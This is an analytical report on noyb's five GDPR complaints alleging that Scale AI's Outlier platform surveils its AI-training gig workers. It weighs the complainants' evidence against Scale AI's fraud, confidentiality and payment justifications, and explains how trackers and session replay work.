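# The complaints accusing Scale AI of spying on the workers who train AI

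## Outlier, Scale AI and the complaints of October 2026

On 27 October 2026 noyb, a privacy group in Vienna, filed five complaints against the American company Scale AI with regulators in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria. Scale AI runs Outlier, an online platform that pays freelancers to write and grade training material for AI models. The complaints allege that Outlier lets other companies' code track these workers on the job, puts them through repeated face checks and does not answer their requests for their own data. noyb says this breaks the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. A day later, Scale AI called the allegations "unfounded and inaccurate" and said it discloses its practices and requires workers' consent, according to *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (EconoTimes, 2026). No regulator had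 established any wrongdoing by 3 November, when *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) reviewed both sides' claims.

### A task from assignment to payment

Reporters Michael Bird and Nathan Schepers described the work in detail in AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, after more than 50 interviews with people who worked for Outlier or its competitors. Their account dates from 2025, so some rates and rules may have changed.

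A new worker signs a non-disclosure agreement, proves their identity and joins a project. Projects have code names such as Jellyfish Rubrics or Laurelin Sun, and most workers do not know which client they are for. Workers train in the project's rules before their first task, and Outlier pays a lower rate or nothing for this training. John, a worker in Brighton, spent two hours preparing for a project that did not go ahead.

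The worker then waits for tasks to appear in a queue, which can stay empty for days or weeks. One worker in Portugal would get an email around one in the morning announcing new tasks and wake up to find that other people had taken them.

When the worker starts a task, an on-screen timer made by the American firm Hubstaff starts too. A common task is to write a prompt, read two models' answers, and judge which is better and why. Some tasks involve less grading. In *Behind the Face of AI*, Clara and B (2026), two anonymous trainers in France, recount working as human chatbots for a large social media company. In Eastern Eye's *Meta-linked Scale AI faces scrutiny over data scraping by gig workers*, contractors report collecting material from social media.

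Each task has a time limit. A worker who exceeds it can abandon the task and stop earning, or continue at a reduced rate. On some projects, a worker who also exceeds a second limit is paid nothing. A teacher in the United States told AlgorithmWatch about spending two hours reworking a document in which the system had flagged two faults. The teacher fixed one but could not find the other before time ran out, and faced being paid nothing.

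So workers can earn less per hour than the advertised rate. John's rate was $15 an hour, but over three months he did about 36 hours of paid work and 12 hours of unpaid training, which comes to $11.25 an hour at best. Specialists can earn far more. *Why every click you make at work*, an analysis for the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, gives a rate of up to $120 an hour for clinicians who write diagnostic questions and rank the models' answers.

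Outlier also pays bonuses for volume. Thomas Le Bonniec, a sociologist who studied the platform for two years, cited workers who had seen offers of $100 to $200 for 200 tasks in 24 hours, or about one task every seven minutes, according to Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI Over Alleged Surveillance* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report.

Outlier treats all these people as independent contractors, and its terms don't guarantee them any work. One contractor told AlgorithmWatch that this left them free to choose when, how and for how long to work. Le Bonniec disagrees: "You work when the platform wants you to and there are tasks available." Both descriptions can be true, since workers may turn down any task but can work only when tasks are available. Former workers have sued Scale AI in California over wages and their status as contractors. The European complaints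 are separate from that dispute, because the GDPR protects freelancers' data as well as employees'.

### Why AI developers pay for it

Developers build a language model from a huge amount of existing text and then refine it with material that people have made or graded for the purpose. If a physicist compares two answers to a physics question, the developer gets a record of which one an expert prefers and can adjust the model to give more answers of that kind. Web pages contain few such records. Privacy International's *Humans in the AI loop* calls high-quality labelled data the crucial element in a model that performs well.

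According to RTÉ, the leading laboratories also look for new material from people at work because they have already used most of the text on the public internet. Some of this material is grim, such as the thousands of crime scene images that people must sort and annotate before a model can learn to write an autopsy report. The sociologist Antonio Casilli reproduces this example from the news agency AFP (Casilli, in *New Report by AFP*).

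### The figure of 900,000 workers

noyb's announcement, *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers*, puts the number of Outlier's freelancers at more than 900,000, which EconoTimes treats as noyb's estimate. Earlier in 2026, RTÉ reported a figure of more than 700,000. In 2025, Outlier's general manager, Xiaote Zhu, said that tens of thousands of people had earned money on the platform in the past year. These figures are from different dates and may count different things, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that the larger ones include many people who signed up but do little or no paid work.

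None of these figures counts the workers in Europe, where the GDPR matters most, or the people Outlier tracked. Each of the five complaints concerns one worker. Euronews' *Why should Big Tech know what you're working on?* (2026) refers in its summary line to the way Outlier "tracks its 900,000 workers", which reads as if the evidence covered everyone, but Popular AI rightly warns that this figure describes only the size of the platform. Many more people could be affected if other workers' browsers loaded the same code, but that would need evidence.

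### Who owns Scale AI and who buys from it

Alexandr Wang founded Scale AI in 2016 to supply people who label data, and Outlier followed in 2023. Early investors included Peter Thiel's Founders Fund, which put in $100 million in 2019. In June 2025 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, took a 49% stake and hired Wang.

RTÉ gives the price as $14.3 billion, but Luís Rijo, who runs the marketing news site PPC Land, gives $14.8 billion (Rijo (2026), in *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers*). His figure comes from the site's coverage at the time of the deal, so it may be an early number that later reports corrected, though that is a guess. Either price values the whole company at around $30 billion, roughly twice its valuation in 2024.

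Meta's 49% stake in Scale AI matters because Meta is also a customer of the company, and because the complaints name Facebook's trackers, among others. Meta therefore has several possible routes to information about Outlier's work, some of them ordinary, such as seeing the data it has paid for. The stake does not by itself show that Meta saw anything about individual workers, and the complaints name only Scale AI as the respondent.

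noyb's announcement lists the other customers as Meta, OpenAI, xAI, Google, Anthropic and the US government. The complaints cite only Meta, OpenAI and xAI, as Rijo points out. noyb bases its inclusion of the US government on Scale AI's May 2026 announcement that the Pentagon's digital and AI office had raised the ceiling of its agreement with the company from $100 million to $500 million. The ceiling is the most the office may order, and an agreement with Scale AI need not involve any Outlier workers.

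The same caution applies to the whole list, since buying from Scale AI is different from buying work done on Outlier. Outlier does not reveal its clients. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* reports that documents point to Google and Meta. The non-profit's earlier investigation found Google's name in an internal document and the names of Meta, OpenAI and Alphabet in a Californian court case.

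### The events of October and the groups behind them

In mid-October 2026 the research group DiPLab, working with Reversing.Works, published its study of Outlier workers in Europe (the DiPLab report). The complaints followed on 27 October. The events behind them began in December 2025, when the first of four workers asked Outlier for a copy of their data. Euronews covered the complaints the same day they were made, with a headline similar to a question from noyb's lawyer Lisa Steinfeld Leiser: "Why should LinkedIn or Facebook know which tasks you're working on?" Scale AI did not immediately reply to Reuters, according to Bot Mutiny. The company rejected the complaints on 28 October.

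The Austrian lawyer and activist Max Schrems founded noyb, a privacy non-profit (Fortune, 2024) whose name is short for "none of your business". It regularly files complaints with regulators against large technology companies such as Meta and Google, and these have often led the authorities to act, according to an AFP report in Courthouse News.

DiPLab (Digital Platform Labor) is a research programme based in Paris. Casilli co-founded it (WageIndicator, *Data workers and AI*), and its members work at French universities and research institutes. Its earlier work includes *Data Work in Egypt* (Raymond, Neveux and colleagues, 2025), which examined the Egyptian workers behind AI systems. Reversing.Works is a collective of security researchers who take software apart to see what data it sends. Intérêt à Agir is a French association that uses lawsuits to bring about wider change.

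These three partners set up their research on AI trainers together, with legal action in mind from the start. That is a reason to check the findings independently, but not to dismiss them. Outsiders can seldom see inside a platform like this without help from workers, and workers who help usually have a grievance. A regulator can also retest the technical evidence.

### The law in outline

The GDPR applies to personal data, meaning any information about a person who can be identified, directly or indirectly. This includes names, but also a log of clicks with no name in it, if an account number or a device's IP address can be traced to the worker. The law also covers companies outside the EU when they monitor the behaviour of people inside it, so it can apply to a firm in San Francisco.

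Most duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. A processor handles data on the controller's behalf and under its instructions, as a payroll firm does for an employer. Scale AI's *Privacy Policy* for its worker platforms names the company and its affiliates, including Smart Ecosystem, Inc., as the controller "where applicable". A separate policy for Scale AI's own staff describes people who do tasks on its platforms as contractors of Smart Ecosystem or its subsidiaries. The complaints are against Scale AI, Inc., so a regulator may have to work out which company made the decisions, although the workers' policy makes it hard for the parent company to deny any part in them.

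A controller also needs a legal basis, one of six grounds on which the GDPR allows the use of personal data. The two that matter most in this dispute are consent and legitimate interests. Consent is valid only if the person gives it freely. A company relying on legitimate interests doesn't need consent, but it must weigh its own need against the person's rights, as Popular AI explains, drawing on the European Commission's guidance. A person can withdraw consent but has to object to a use based on legitimate interests, and the company may contest the objection.

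Each EU country has a data protection authority, a public regulator that investigates complaints and can fine a company or order it to change its practices. Anyone who thinks a company has broken the GDPR in handling their data can complain to an authority, for instance in the country where they live or work, and can have a non-profit such as noyb act for them. The complainant sets out the facts, attaches evidence and asks for particular measures. In this case, noyb wants the authorities to investigate and consider fines.

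A complaint does not by itself prove its allegations. The authority hears the company's side, can gather its own evidence, and may reject the complaint in whole or in part. It cannot award damages, so the worker would have to go to court for those.

When a company has its main EU office in one country, that country's authority usually takes the lead. In an earlier case against Whitebridge, a company based in Lithuania, noyb (2025) named the Lithuanian inspectorate as the competent authority. According to the complaints, Scale AI has no such office in the EU, so each worker complained in the country where they live and work. The French complaint (C109-01) went to the CNIL in Paris, two Austrian ones (C109-02 and C109-03) to the Datenschutzbehörde in Vienna, the Italian one (C109-04) to the Garante in Rome, and the Dutch one (C109-05) to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens in The Hague. Without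 a lead authority, the four regulators could work at different speeds and reach different conclusions about the same platform.

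## The complainants' case that Outlier's monitoring is unlawful

All five complaints make the same three accusations, according to Rijo, who quotes from the published versions. One is about trackers, pieces of third-party code on a web page that report a visitor's activity to another company. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of a Reuters report, noyb says up to 19 trackers followed workers on the job, and the tracking included recording keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. Advertisers put the same tools on their own websites, but noyb objects that Outlier used them on people at work without valid consent.

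Workers also had to send an identity document and a video of their face to Persona, an identity verification firm. noyb calls these checks invasive and says workers had to repeat them without explanation. It argues that the checks broke the EU's rules on biometric data, which are stricter than its rules on most other personal data. noyb also says that workers asked Scale AI for their own data and never got an answer.

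### The argument behind the accusations

noyb's reasoning runs roughly as follows. Workers depend on Outlier for pay. Outlier monitors them more than the work requires, and it does not tell them enough for them to object. Scale AI therefore has no legal basis for the monitoring.

On workers' dependence, noyb says that platforms organise the work of more than 40 million people, and that many platforms wrongly label these people self-employed, which can lower their pay and deprive them of social benefits. Outlier's workers must also pass a face check to earn money. Someone who has to agree or lose the work has little real choice, so noyb can argue that consent isn't freely given, and is therefore invalid, even where a worker clicked "I agree".

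Without consent, Scale AI could rely on legitimate interests, or claim that it needs the data to carry out its contract with the worker. Either way, it would have to show that the data are necessary. noyb's lawyer Lisa Steinfeld Leiser, quoted by Rijo, says that constant tracking at work "really goes against all reasonable expectations". Her wording is close to that of the GDPR, which requires a company relying on legitimate interests to consider what people can reasonably expect. A physicist grading a model's answers may well expect Outlier to time the task, but not expect Facebook or LinkedIn to receive data about it. For trackers, the EU's ePrivacy rules also generally require consent before a website stores or reads information on someone's device, unless the service strictly needs it.

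Workers can refuse or object only to monitoring they know about. Thomas Le Bonniec of DiPLab says in noyb's announcement that the system "only thrives because of its deliberate lack of transparency". Workers who could not tell from the platform what it collected had a legal right to ask, but according to noyb, the requests went unanswered.

Outlier's insistence that its workers are independent also strengthens the argument somewhat. *Beschwerde von Datenschutz-NGOs* (Bergt, 2026) reports noyb's criticism that the company takes people on as self-employed and then subjects them to invasive surveillance. Scale AI says its platforms let people work when and where they want. Customers normally judge a contractor's finished work, so Scale AI has to explain why it also needs to track clicks. One possible answer is that a customer paying by the hour has some reason to check the hours worked.

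### The five workers and what noyb asks for

noyb represents one Outlier worker in each complaint, under Article 80(1) of the GDPR. The published versions hide the workers' names and addresses and several of the dates.

The complaints make the same accusations and differ mainly in each worker's evidence. Hetzscholdt (2026) published an analysis of the documents in *On 27 October 2026 privacy group noyb filed five GDPR complaints*. He credits the analysis to ChatGPT-6, so its details need checking against the originals. It describes recordings of the traffic between workers' browsers and other companies, and dated requests for data that went unanswered for months. noyb's figure of 19 trackers is a maximum, which suggests that the number varied between workers. Workers may also have used different Persona products at different times.

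These differences could affect the outcome. A regulator has to establish what each worker's browser sent and what that worker had agreed to at the time, and findings about the French worker may not apply to the Italian one. The Austrian authority received two of the complaints, so it can at least compare two workers' records.

noyb wants the regulators to fine Scale AI and to examine how Outlier assigns tasks, as Bot Mutiny reports. The request about tasks reaches beyond privacy in the everyday sense, to the software that helps decide who gets paid work. In its earlier case against Whitebridge, noyb also asked the Lithuanian authority to make the company answer access requests and stop unlawful processing, according to Courthouse News. Orders of that kind would help the five workers more directly than a fine, which goes to the state.

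### How DiPLab studied the platform

Much of the evidence for noyb's argument comes from the DiPLab report *Surveillance at scale*. The researchers interviewed 35 Outlier workers in Europe (La Nación, *Cómo es trabajar de entrenar y evaluar a una IA*, 2026; Ciraolo, *Sfruttati e sorvegliati*, IrpiMedia, 2026). According to Hetzscholdt, the interviews covered 13 countries, and the researchers also analysed the browser traffic of 11 workers and read 94 task instruction manuals.

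Workers can describe their pay, their hours and the checks they notice, but they cannot see most trackers, so the claims about trackers depend on the traffic analysis. The manuals record Outlier's instructions, so evidence of what it told people to do doesn't depend on their memories. Ciraolo reports that the researchers identified 16 monitoring tools, while the complaints cite up to 19. The counts may differ because they cover different workers or use different definitions of a tracker.

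### What the workers said

Most people in the sample have university degrees and live in countries with a high cost of living. Ciraolo puts their average pay at about €1,200 a month, or 30% below the cost of living. That implies a cost of living of around €1,700 a month, which can only be a rough guide if the interviews covered 13 countries.

Interviewees recalled social media recruitment campaigns that promised up to $30 or $40 an hour. At those rates, a week of full-time work would earn about €1,200. So these workers either did few paid hours or earned well below the advertised rate. A monthly average cannot show which, because €1,200 a month is about €7 an hour for someone working 40 hours a week and €14 for someone working 20.

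The interviews suggest that unpaid time explains part of the gap. Outlier releases tasks in batches that several workers can see at once, and workers claim a task by clicking on it. Once a batch runs out, workers don't know when the next will arrive, and Outlier does not pay them for waiting. Hetzscholdt also lists unpaid preparation among the findings, along with differing pay rates and game-like incentives.

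Tasks usually had a limit of around 20 minutes, and workers who ran over got half pay. One former worker told IrpiMedia that they finished each task as fast as they could and went straight to the next, because otherwise other people would take the work. They had joined as an unemployed student in the middle of a move who needed money for rent.

Complaints about pay extend beyond Outlier. AlgorithmWatch reports that the outsourcing companies managing the human work behind AI face accusations of exploitation, underpayment and wage theft.

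Nag (2026), in *KI-selskap samler inn arbeidernes persondata*, reports for the Norwegian newspaper Klassekampen that the interviewees said they often had to share biometric data. Nag describes AI companies as stealing sensitive information from their workers. The evidence on the face checks does not support so strong a claim, since workers knew they were handing over their documents and videos. The dispute about those checks is over whether workers had a fair choice and what happened to the data afterwards.

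Hetzscholdt also mentions psychological strain. Being watched may well contribute to it, but so could the time limits, competition for tasks and unpredictable income, and interviews alone can't separate these causes.

### What a small sample can show

The 35 interviewees are not a random sample of Outlier's workers in Europe, so their average of €1,200 can't be taken as an estimate of what those workers earn. People with a grievance are more likely to talk to researchers, particularly researchers considering legal action, and workers who earn good money on the platform have a reason to stay quiet. That could make the average much too low. But people who rely on the platform for most of their income may also be more willing to take part, which could make it much too high.

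The sample is more useful for showing how the platform works. If several workers in different countries independently describe losing half their pay for a slow task, Outlier very probably had such a rule on at least some projects. The traffic recordings are stronger evidence still, because a website usually serves much the same code to many visitors. But settings can differ by country, date and what a person accepted in a cookie banner, and 11 workers may not cover all the variations.

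The size of the sample matters less for the complaints, because a regulator can find that Scale AI broke the law in one worker's case without knowing how many others had the same experience. The number becomes important when the regulator sets a fine, which under the GDPR depends partly on how many people were affected.

### Whether bad working conditions make the monitoring unlawful

Low pay and empty queues do not breach the GDPR, and a data protection authority has no power to raise wages. Whether Scale AI handles workers' data lawfully does not depend on how well it pays them. Most of the interview findings are therefore relevant to a different dispute, closer to the one over wages and contractor status in California.

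Workers' financial circumstances do matter for consent, because a person who needs the money for rent is in a poor position to refuse a face check. Not every worker is in that position, and La Nación describes people who do the work in spare moments. But the argument requires only that workers lose something by refusing, and a part-timer who refuses the check also loses the work.

Working conditions would matter more to the complainants' case if the monitoring influenced who gets tasks. According to Ciraolo, an automated system assigns the work using data on performance and behaviour that Outlier collected without consent. This seems slightly at odds with the finding that workers race to click on tasks that several of them can see. Both could be true if software decides who sees a batch and the fastest of those workers get the tasks. If so, the monitoring would affect what workers earn, and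 noyb's request that regulators examine task assignment would follow from its privacy claims. The interviews can't establish this, because workers see only the tasks that reach them.

### How far the argument holds

In noyb's announcement, Le Bonniec says people would see this surveillance as "unacceptable in any other form of employment" in the EU. The complaints don't need a claim that strong, and employers elsewhere do some of what he describes. Research for the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, describes algorithmic management as already widespread in more traditional workplaces, and its definition of the term includes data collection and surveillance. The foundation shares his worry and warns that constant surveillance harms workers' rights, trust and mental health.

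Outlier is not unusual among online platforms either. Eurofound's *Algorithmic control* (2026), which draws on a large survey of platform workers in Europe, treats this kind of digital management as typical of online work, for software developers as well as people doing very small tasks. Le Bonniec would have a stronger case with a narrower claim about advertising trackers. An office worker may accept that their employer logs what they do, but would probably be surprised to learn that a social network received part of the log.

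The claim that workers don't know enough is easier to attack. Scale AI's privacy policy for its worker platforms mentions facial measurements and sharing data with advertising networks, according to Hetzscholdt. noyb therefore needs to show that the policy is too vague or that Outlier went beyond it. Le Bonniec's word "deliberate" would be even harder to prove, though a regulator can find a breach without proving intent.

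The conclusion is also too broad if it covers all the monitoring. Under the GDPR, each use of data needs its own justification. Preventing account sales is a plausible reason for some identity checks, but not for an advertising tracker on a task page. A regulator could reject the trackers and accept some of the face checks. The complaint about unanswered requests would still stand either way, because a company has to respond to such requests even if it uses the data lawfully.

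noyb is a campaigner as well as the workers' representative, and its announcement reads that way. It states as fact that the surveillance "clearly violates" workers' rights, which is the question that it has asked the regulators to decide. Le Bonniec is not an outside commentator on the case either, since DiPLab helped noyb bring it. DiPLab's earlier work has political backing too: The Left group in the European Parliament supported a report on small online tasks and AI production that DiPLab, Weizenbaum Institute and DAIR Institute (2024) published.

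This probably influenced which workers became complainants, but it doesn't show that any traffic recording is false or that Scale AI answered any of the requests. A campaign group looking for a strong case has little reason to choose a worker who received their data within a month of asking, so the five complaints can't show how often Scale AI fails to reply. A regulator could find out by asking the company for its full record of requests from European workers and the dates it answered them.

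## Scale AI's case for monitoring and identity checks

On 28 October 2026, Scale AI told Reuters that it discloses its practices and that workers agree to them. It said it verifies and monitors workers to stop fraud, keep clients' projects confidential and pay people correctly. It also said that it doesn't sell workers' personal data or use it to train customers' models, Popular AI reports. A spokesperson described a separate tool that records time and screen activity on some projects, and said workers opt in to it and switch it on themselves, according to EconoTimes.

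The company gave The Register much the same answer. According to Rijo, it rejected "the report's claims", so it may have been responding to the DiPLab report rather than the complaints.

### What the denials cover

Outlier's privacy policy of March 2026 names Persona and lists selfies, activity records, device identifiers and cookie data among the data Scale AI may collect, according to Popular AI. noyb objects that workers had to repeat the face checks without explanation. EconoTimes reports that Scale AI reserves the right in the policy to check people's identity and skills at sign-up and periodically afterwards. That is a general explanation, but a worker who suddenly has to send another video still doesn't know what prompted the request.

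Scale AI's claim that workers consent is weaker. Popular AI points out that the company's notice on screen monitoring relies on legitimate interests rather than consent, so the company may have meant consent in the everyday sense of clicking "agree".

Scale AI's statements about selling data and the screen tool don't address noyb's main objection. noyb asks why Facebook or LinkedIn should know what someone is working on. Outlier could give them that information without selling it, and its privacy policy allows sharing with advertising networks. Workers may well start the screen tool themselves, but trackers load automatically with the web page.

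### The black market in accounts

Scale AI's best argument is about fraud, and much of the evidence for it comes from one of Outlier's critics. Bird and Schepers went undercover for AlgorithmWatch among people who buy, sell and rent accounts on Outlier and similar platforms.

The trade in accounts exists because Outlier sets pay by what is customary in each country, so a task earns more on a European or North American account than on an Indian one. Someone in a low-wage country can buy an account registered in a richer country and keep the earnings, or work on an account whose owner stays involved and splits the pay with them.

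Posing as a Spanish resident called Bartolome, the reporters joined a WhatsApp group of about 1,000 members that offered accounts. A man with a Kenyan phone number, who called himself Felix, asked for Bartolome's address and phone number so he could register an Outlier account in Bartolome's name. To appear to be in Spain, Felix used a residential proxy, a service that routes internet traffic through a home internet connection. Platforms can recognise and block the addresses of commercial VPNs, which also hide a user's location, but a home connection looks like any other customer's. Outlier then texted Bartolome's phone and asked for a photo ID, at which point the reporters stopped.

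A willing seller would have passed Outlier's sign-up checks with a genuine ID and phone number, despite never intending to do the work. The strongest argument for repeating the face checks is that Outlier has to check again after sign-up to find out who is using the account now. Repeated checks should work better against sold accounts than rented ones, since an owner who takes a share of the pay has a reason to appear on camera when asked.

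The reporters also tested the account rental market by using a Romanian alias to advertise for people to work on an account in return for 40% of its earnings. They spoke to six people from Kenya, who all said they used residential proxies to get round Outlier's location blocking. One said the owner of a Canadian account gave him 50%. Another sent images of his work on an Italian account, showing project names, dates and the proxy's address. Felix said he prepared ten false accounts every day, though his word is the only evidence for that figure.

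Several groups of people lose from this trade:

- **Buyers.** The reporters paid $70 for an account that supposedly earned $35 an hour, then another $30 for a browser add-on. The seller demanded $50 more and never handed over the account.
- **The people who do the work.** They may get half the pay or less, and have nobody to complain to if the owner keeps it all.
- **Account owners.** They give their identity details to strangers, some of whom may be criminals. Another member of the WhatsApp group invited Bartolome to join a credit card fraud.
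- **Clients.** They don't know who is handling their material.
- **Other workers.** They compete for the same limited supply of tasks.

Clients don't necessarily get worse work. A mathematician in Nairobi may grade a proof as well as one in Milan, and the man with the Canadian account thought Outlier suspended people mainly for poor work. Scale AI also helps create the problem by paying different rates in different countries. Equal rates would remove much of the incentive, but probably not all of it. Remotasks, Outlier's sister platform, closed its Kenyan business in March 2024, and people who had worked there may want an account whatever it pays.

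Some anecdotal evidence suggests that Outlier's monitoring catches these accounts. A man who said he ran a team of Kenyan workers complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts. He couldn't work out how it had spotted them, but was sure the proxies weren't the cause. This fits Outlier's statement to AlgorithmWatch that it uses "real-time behavioral signals" as well as identity checks. An American student who works for Outlier in Germany had also noticed many more bans. Outlier gave no direct answer when the reporters asked whether it could be certain that the people who sign up are the ones doing the tasks.

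AlgorithmWatch adds that companies like Outlier are obliged to verify their workers, much as banks must check their customers, though it doesn't name a law that requires this. Such an obligation would help Scale AI justify asking for an identity document, but would be a much weaker justification for recording clicks.

### Spam and machine-written answers

Verified workers can cheat too. Scale AI ran a programme called Bulba Experts to train Google's AI systems, and was supposed to staff it with experts in the relevant fields. Futurism reports that, according to internal documents obtained by the magazine Inc., contributors flooded the programme with spam between March 2023 and April 2024, including gibberish, false information and text generated by GPT, OpenAI's language model.

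Text from a chatbot can be worse for a client than gibberish. A reviewer can spot and delete gibberish, but a fluent chatbot answer may pass as an expert's, and then the client has paid for human judgement and trained its model on another model's output. Because the finished text often doesn't show how it was produced, Scale AI has a reason to monitor the process as well as check the result. A screenshot might show a chatbot open beside the task, but it would not catch someone reading answers off a phone. A face check would not help either, because the right person would be at the keyboard.

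In *The Meta-Scale AI Partnership*, Antonio Casilli blames the company more than the workers. He writes that Scale AI hired many people for its "expert" programmes without properly vetting them, and deliberately gave workers tasks that didn't match their skills in order to justify low pay. As a co-founder of DiPLab he isn't neutral, but his explanation is compatible with Scale AI's, because poor vetting lets in people who can't do the work, and some of them will then use a chatbot. If he is right, Scale AI could have prevented part of the problem by testing applicants better, and a regulator may ask why it chose to monitor workers instead.

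Scale AI's own records suggest that it took cheating seriously and sometimes accused the wrong people. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* describes spreadsheets that listed contractors' personal email addresses beside labels such as "high quality" and "cheating". Other files named contractors whom the company had "mistakenly banned".

### Clients' secrets and the leaks of 2025

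Those spreadsheets became public because Scale AI kept them in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open and, in some cases, edit. The same practice exposed confidential material from Google, Meta and xAI. GuruFocus' *Scale AI Faces Security Concerns Over Use of Public Google Docs* (2025) reports 85 sensitive documents and no evidence of a breach, though experts warned that the practice left the company vulnerable to hackers.

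Monitoring workers would almost certainly not have prevented this leak. Contractors opened the documents because their work required it, so screenshots would have shown them doing their jobs. Scale AI's sharing settings were at fault, and the company responded by prohibiting public sharing. Monitoring might help when a worker copies a client's instructions and passes them on, mostly by identifying the culprit afterwards, though the prospect of being caught may deter some people.

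Scale AI's other well-known case of 2025 didn't involve Outlier workers either. In September it sued its competitor Mercor, alleging that a former Scale AI executive had downloaded more than 100 confidential documents and shared them with Mercor, his new employer, according to Axios' *Scale AI sues rival "unicorn" Mercor* (2025). If the allegation is true, Scale AI has good reason to worry about its secrets, but images of freelancers' screens would not have protected those documents.

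A better argument for confidentiality is that it protects the people whose data appear in the tasks. *Meta contractors say they can see Facebook users sharing private information* (Smith, 2025) reports that four contract workers, hired for Meta through Outlier and another platform, told Business Insider they had reviewed conversations between users and Meta's chatbots that included real names, phone numbers and email addresses. If one of these workers rents out their account, a stranger using a false identity can read those conversations. Scale AI can therefore argue that checking workers' identities also protects users' privacy, including that of Europeans covered by the GDPR.

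The same argument counts against some of the trackers. The researchers say activity records from Outlier could be used to replay a work session. If the replay shows the task itself, another company has a copy of the client's confidential material, and perhaps of a chatbot user's phone number. Scale AI may have contracts that require these companies to keep the material secret, but it would be hard to argue that sending it to them protects it.

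The Google Docs episode is also relevant to how much information Scale AI should collect. The exposed information included workers' email addresses and payment details, and every extra screen image or identity document is another record that the company or its suppliers could lose.

### Paying the right amount

Outlier pays many of its workers for their time and can't see them at their desks, so it needs some record of their hours. A good record can also help workers, because someone who can prove they worked three hours can challenge a payment for two. The files that Scale AI left exposed show that pay disputes happen.

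A timer provides most of what Outlier needs to pay workers accurately. Screenshots help only if the company suspects that a worker left the timer running while not working. Outlier can also use the records to pay people less. Benzinga reports that a California lawsuit accuses Scale AI of taking periodic screenshots and docking pay when tasks exceeded their estimated time. In that case, "accurate" payment means payment that follows Outlier's own rules, which some workers consider unfair.

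### Which measures these reasons support

Scale AI defends its tools together, but they differ widely in how well its reasons fit them.

| Measure | Purpose it could serve | What Scale AI would still need to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Identity document at sign-up | Fraud: confirming that a real person registered | How it detects accounts that the owner later sells or rents |
| Repeated face checks | Fraud: confirming that the same person is still using the account | Why it checks a particular worker again, and how often |
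| Timer | Payment | Very little |
| Screen images | Fraud and payment, and to some extent confidentiality | Why better vetting and review of finished work would not be enough |
| Recording of clicks and typing by an analytics firm | Possibly fraud | Whether it uses the recordings to detect fraud at all |
| Advertising trackers | None of the three | Why they run on pages where people work |

The purpose of recording clicks and typing is the least clear. According to EconoTimes, the French complaint alleges that Fullstory, an analytics service, logged cursor activity and keyboard input. Such data could show that someone pasted in a long answer, or that an account's typing rhythm changed overnight. They could be the "behavioral signals" that Outlier mentioned to AlgorithmWatch. But website owners also use such services to see where visitors get stuck, and Scale AI has not publicly said why it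 uses Fullstory.

Outlier recruits on social media, so it could plausibly use advertising trackers to learn which advertisements bring in people who go on to do tasks. But marketing is not among the three reasons Scale AI gave Reuters. Outlier would also need only a single signal, sent when a recruit finishes their first task, to know whether the advertisement had worked. A connection to Google is more ambiguous than one to LinkedIn or TikTok because Google supplies security tools as well as advertising, so a regulator would have to check which Google service was running.

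### Questions Scale AI has not answered in public

Scale AI called the allegations inaccurate, but in the published accounts of its replies it does not identify any fact that noyb got wrong. Neither Popular AI nor EconoTimes reports that the company explained the advertising trackers or responded about the workers who say they asked for their data and heard nothing. The accounts also contain no figures on how much fraud Outlier finds, or how much of it the face checks and screen images catch. Scale AI has to show that the monitoring is necessary, so favorable figures would help it considerably.

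Scale AI has some reason to say little. It may prefer to argue its case before the regulators, and explaining how Outlier caught the man who lost 40 accounts would presumably help him avoid being caught again. But this justifies secrecy only about fraud detection. Scale AI could explain what LinkedIn's tracker was for, and give the dates on which it answered workers' requests, without helping anyone sell accounts.

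## What the trackers sent, and whether Big Tech could see workers' tasks

noyb makes two separate claims about the data that left workers' browsers. It says companies such as Facebook, TikTok and LinkedIn received details of the pages workers had open. It also says that a tool on Outlier's pages logged typing and mouse movements closely enough for someone to replay a work session. It is easy to run these claims together, but they involve different kinds of company and very different amounts of detail. According to EconoTimes, the French complaint attributes the logging to Fullstory, which is an analytics firm and not a social network.

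### How a tracker works

A web page can make the browser load code from another company. If a page on Outlier includes Facebook's tracker, the worker's browser downloads a short program from Facebook and runs it. The program reads a few facts about the page and the browser, then sends them to Facebook in the same kind of request a browser uses to load a picture, without the worker seeing anything happen. Facebook can't add this program to Outlier's pages by itself. Someone at Scale AI has to add it, or use a tool that does, which is why the complaints are against Scale AI and not Facebook.

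If a worker in Lyon opened a task, the request might look like this. All the values are fictional, including the project name.

| Part of the request | Example | What the recipient can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Account number of the website | 7781204 | The page belongs to Outlier |
| Event | Page view | Someone has opened a page |
| Page address | /projects/copper-heron/task/48213 | The project and the task |
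| Identifier | b41f-90c2 | This is the same browser as on earlier visits |
| IP address | 203.0.113.24 | The worker's internet provider and rough location |
| Browser and screen | Firefox on Windows, 1920 × 1080 | Details that help to tell one device from another |
| Time | 10:14:07 | When the person was working |

The tracker's program supplies most of these fields, but every internet connection includes the IP address because the server needs it to reply.

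The identifier links the browser's activity to a person. It often comes from a cookie, a small piece of text that a website stores in the browser. If the worker has logged in to a social network on the same browser, the network may be able to match its cookie to the worker's account. This can fail because some browsers now block other companies' cookies by default. If the tracker sends an email address, the network can use that to make the match more reliably.

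A series of requests reveals more than a single request. If the same browser opens task 48213 at 10:14 and task 48214 at 10:35, the first task probably took about 21 minutes. After a few weeks, the recipient could work out the worker's usual hours, but it still wouldn't have the prompts the worker wrote or the answers they compared.

How much the recipient learns about the task depends mostly on the page address. The address in the fictional example names the project. If Outlier's real addresses contain only a long random number, Facebook would learn that someone was working on Outlier, but not what they were working on. Popular AI describes the data as IP addresses, identifiers and "page details", and "page details" could mean either kind of address. A regulator can settle this quickly by reading the addresses in the workers' traffic recordings.

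### How session replay works

Session replay tools capture much more. The French regulator CNIL, which received one of the complaints, describes them in its *Draft recommendation concerning session replay tools* (2026) as capturing a person's whole path through a website, including mouse movements, clicks, scrolling and typing. Website owners mostly use them to find faults. For example, an online shop can replay a customer's failed order to see which button didn't work.

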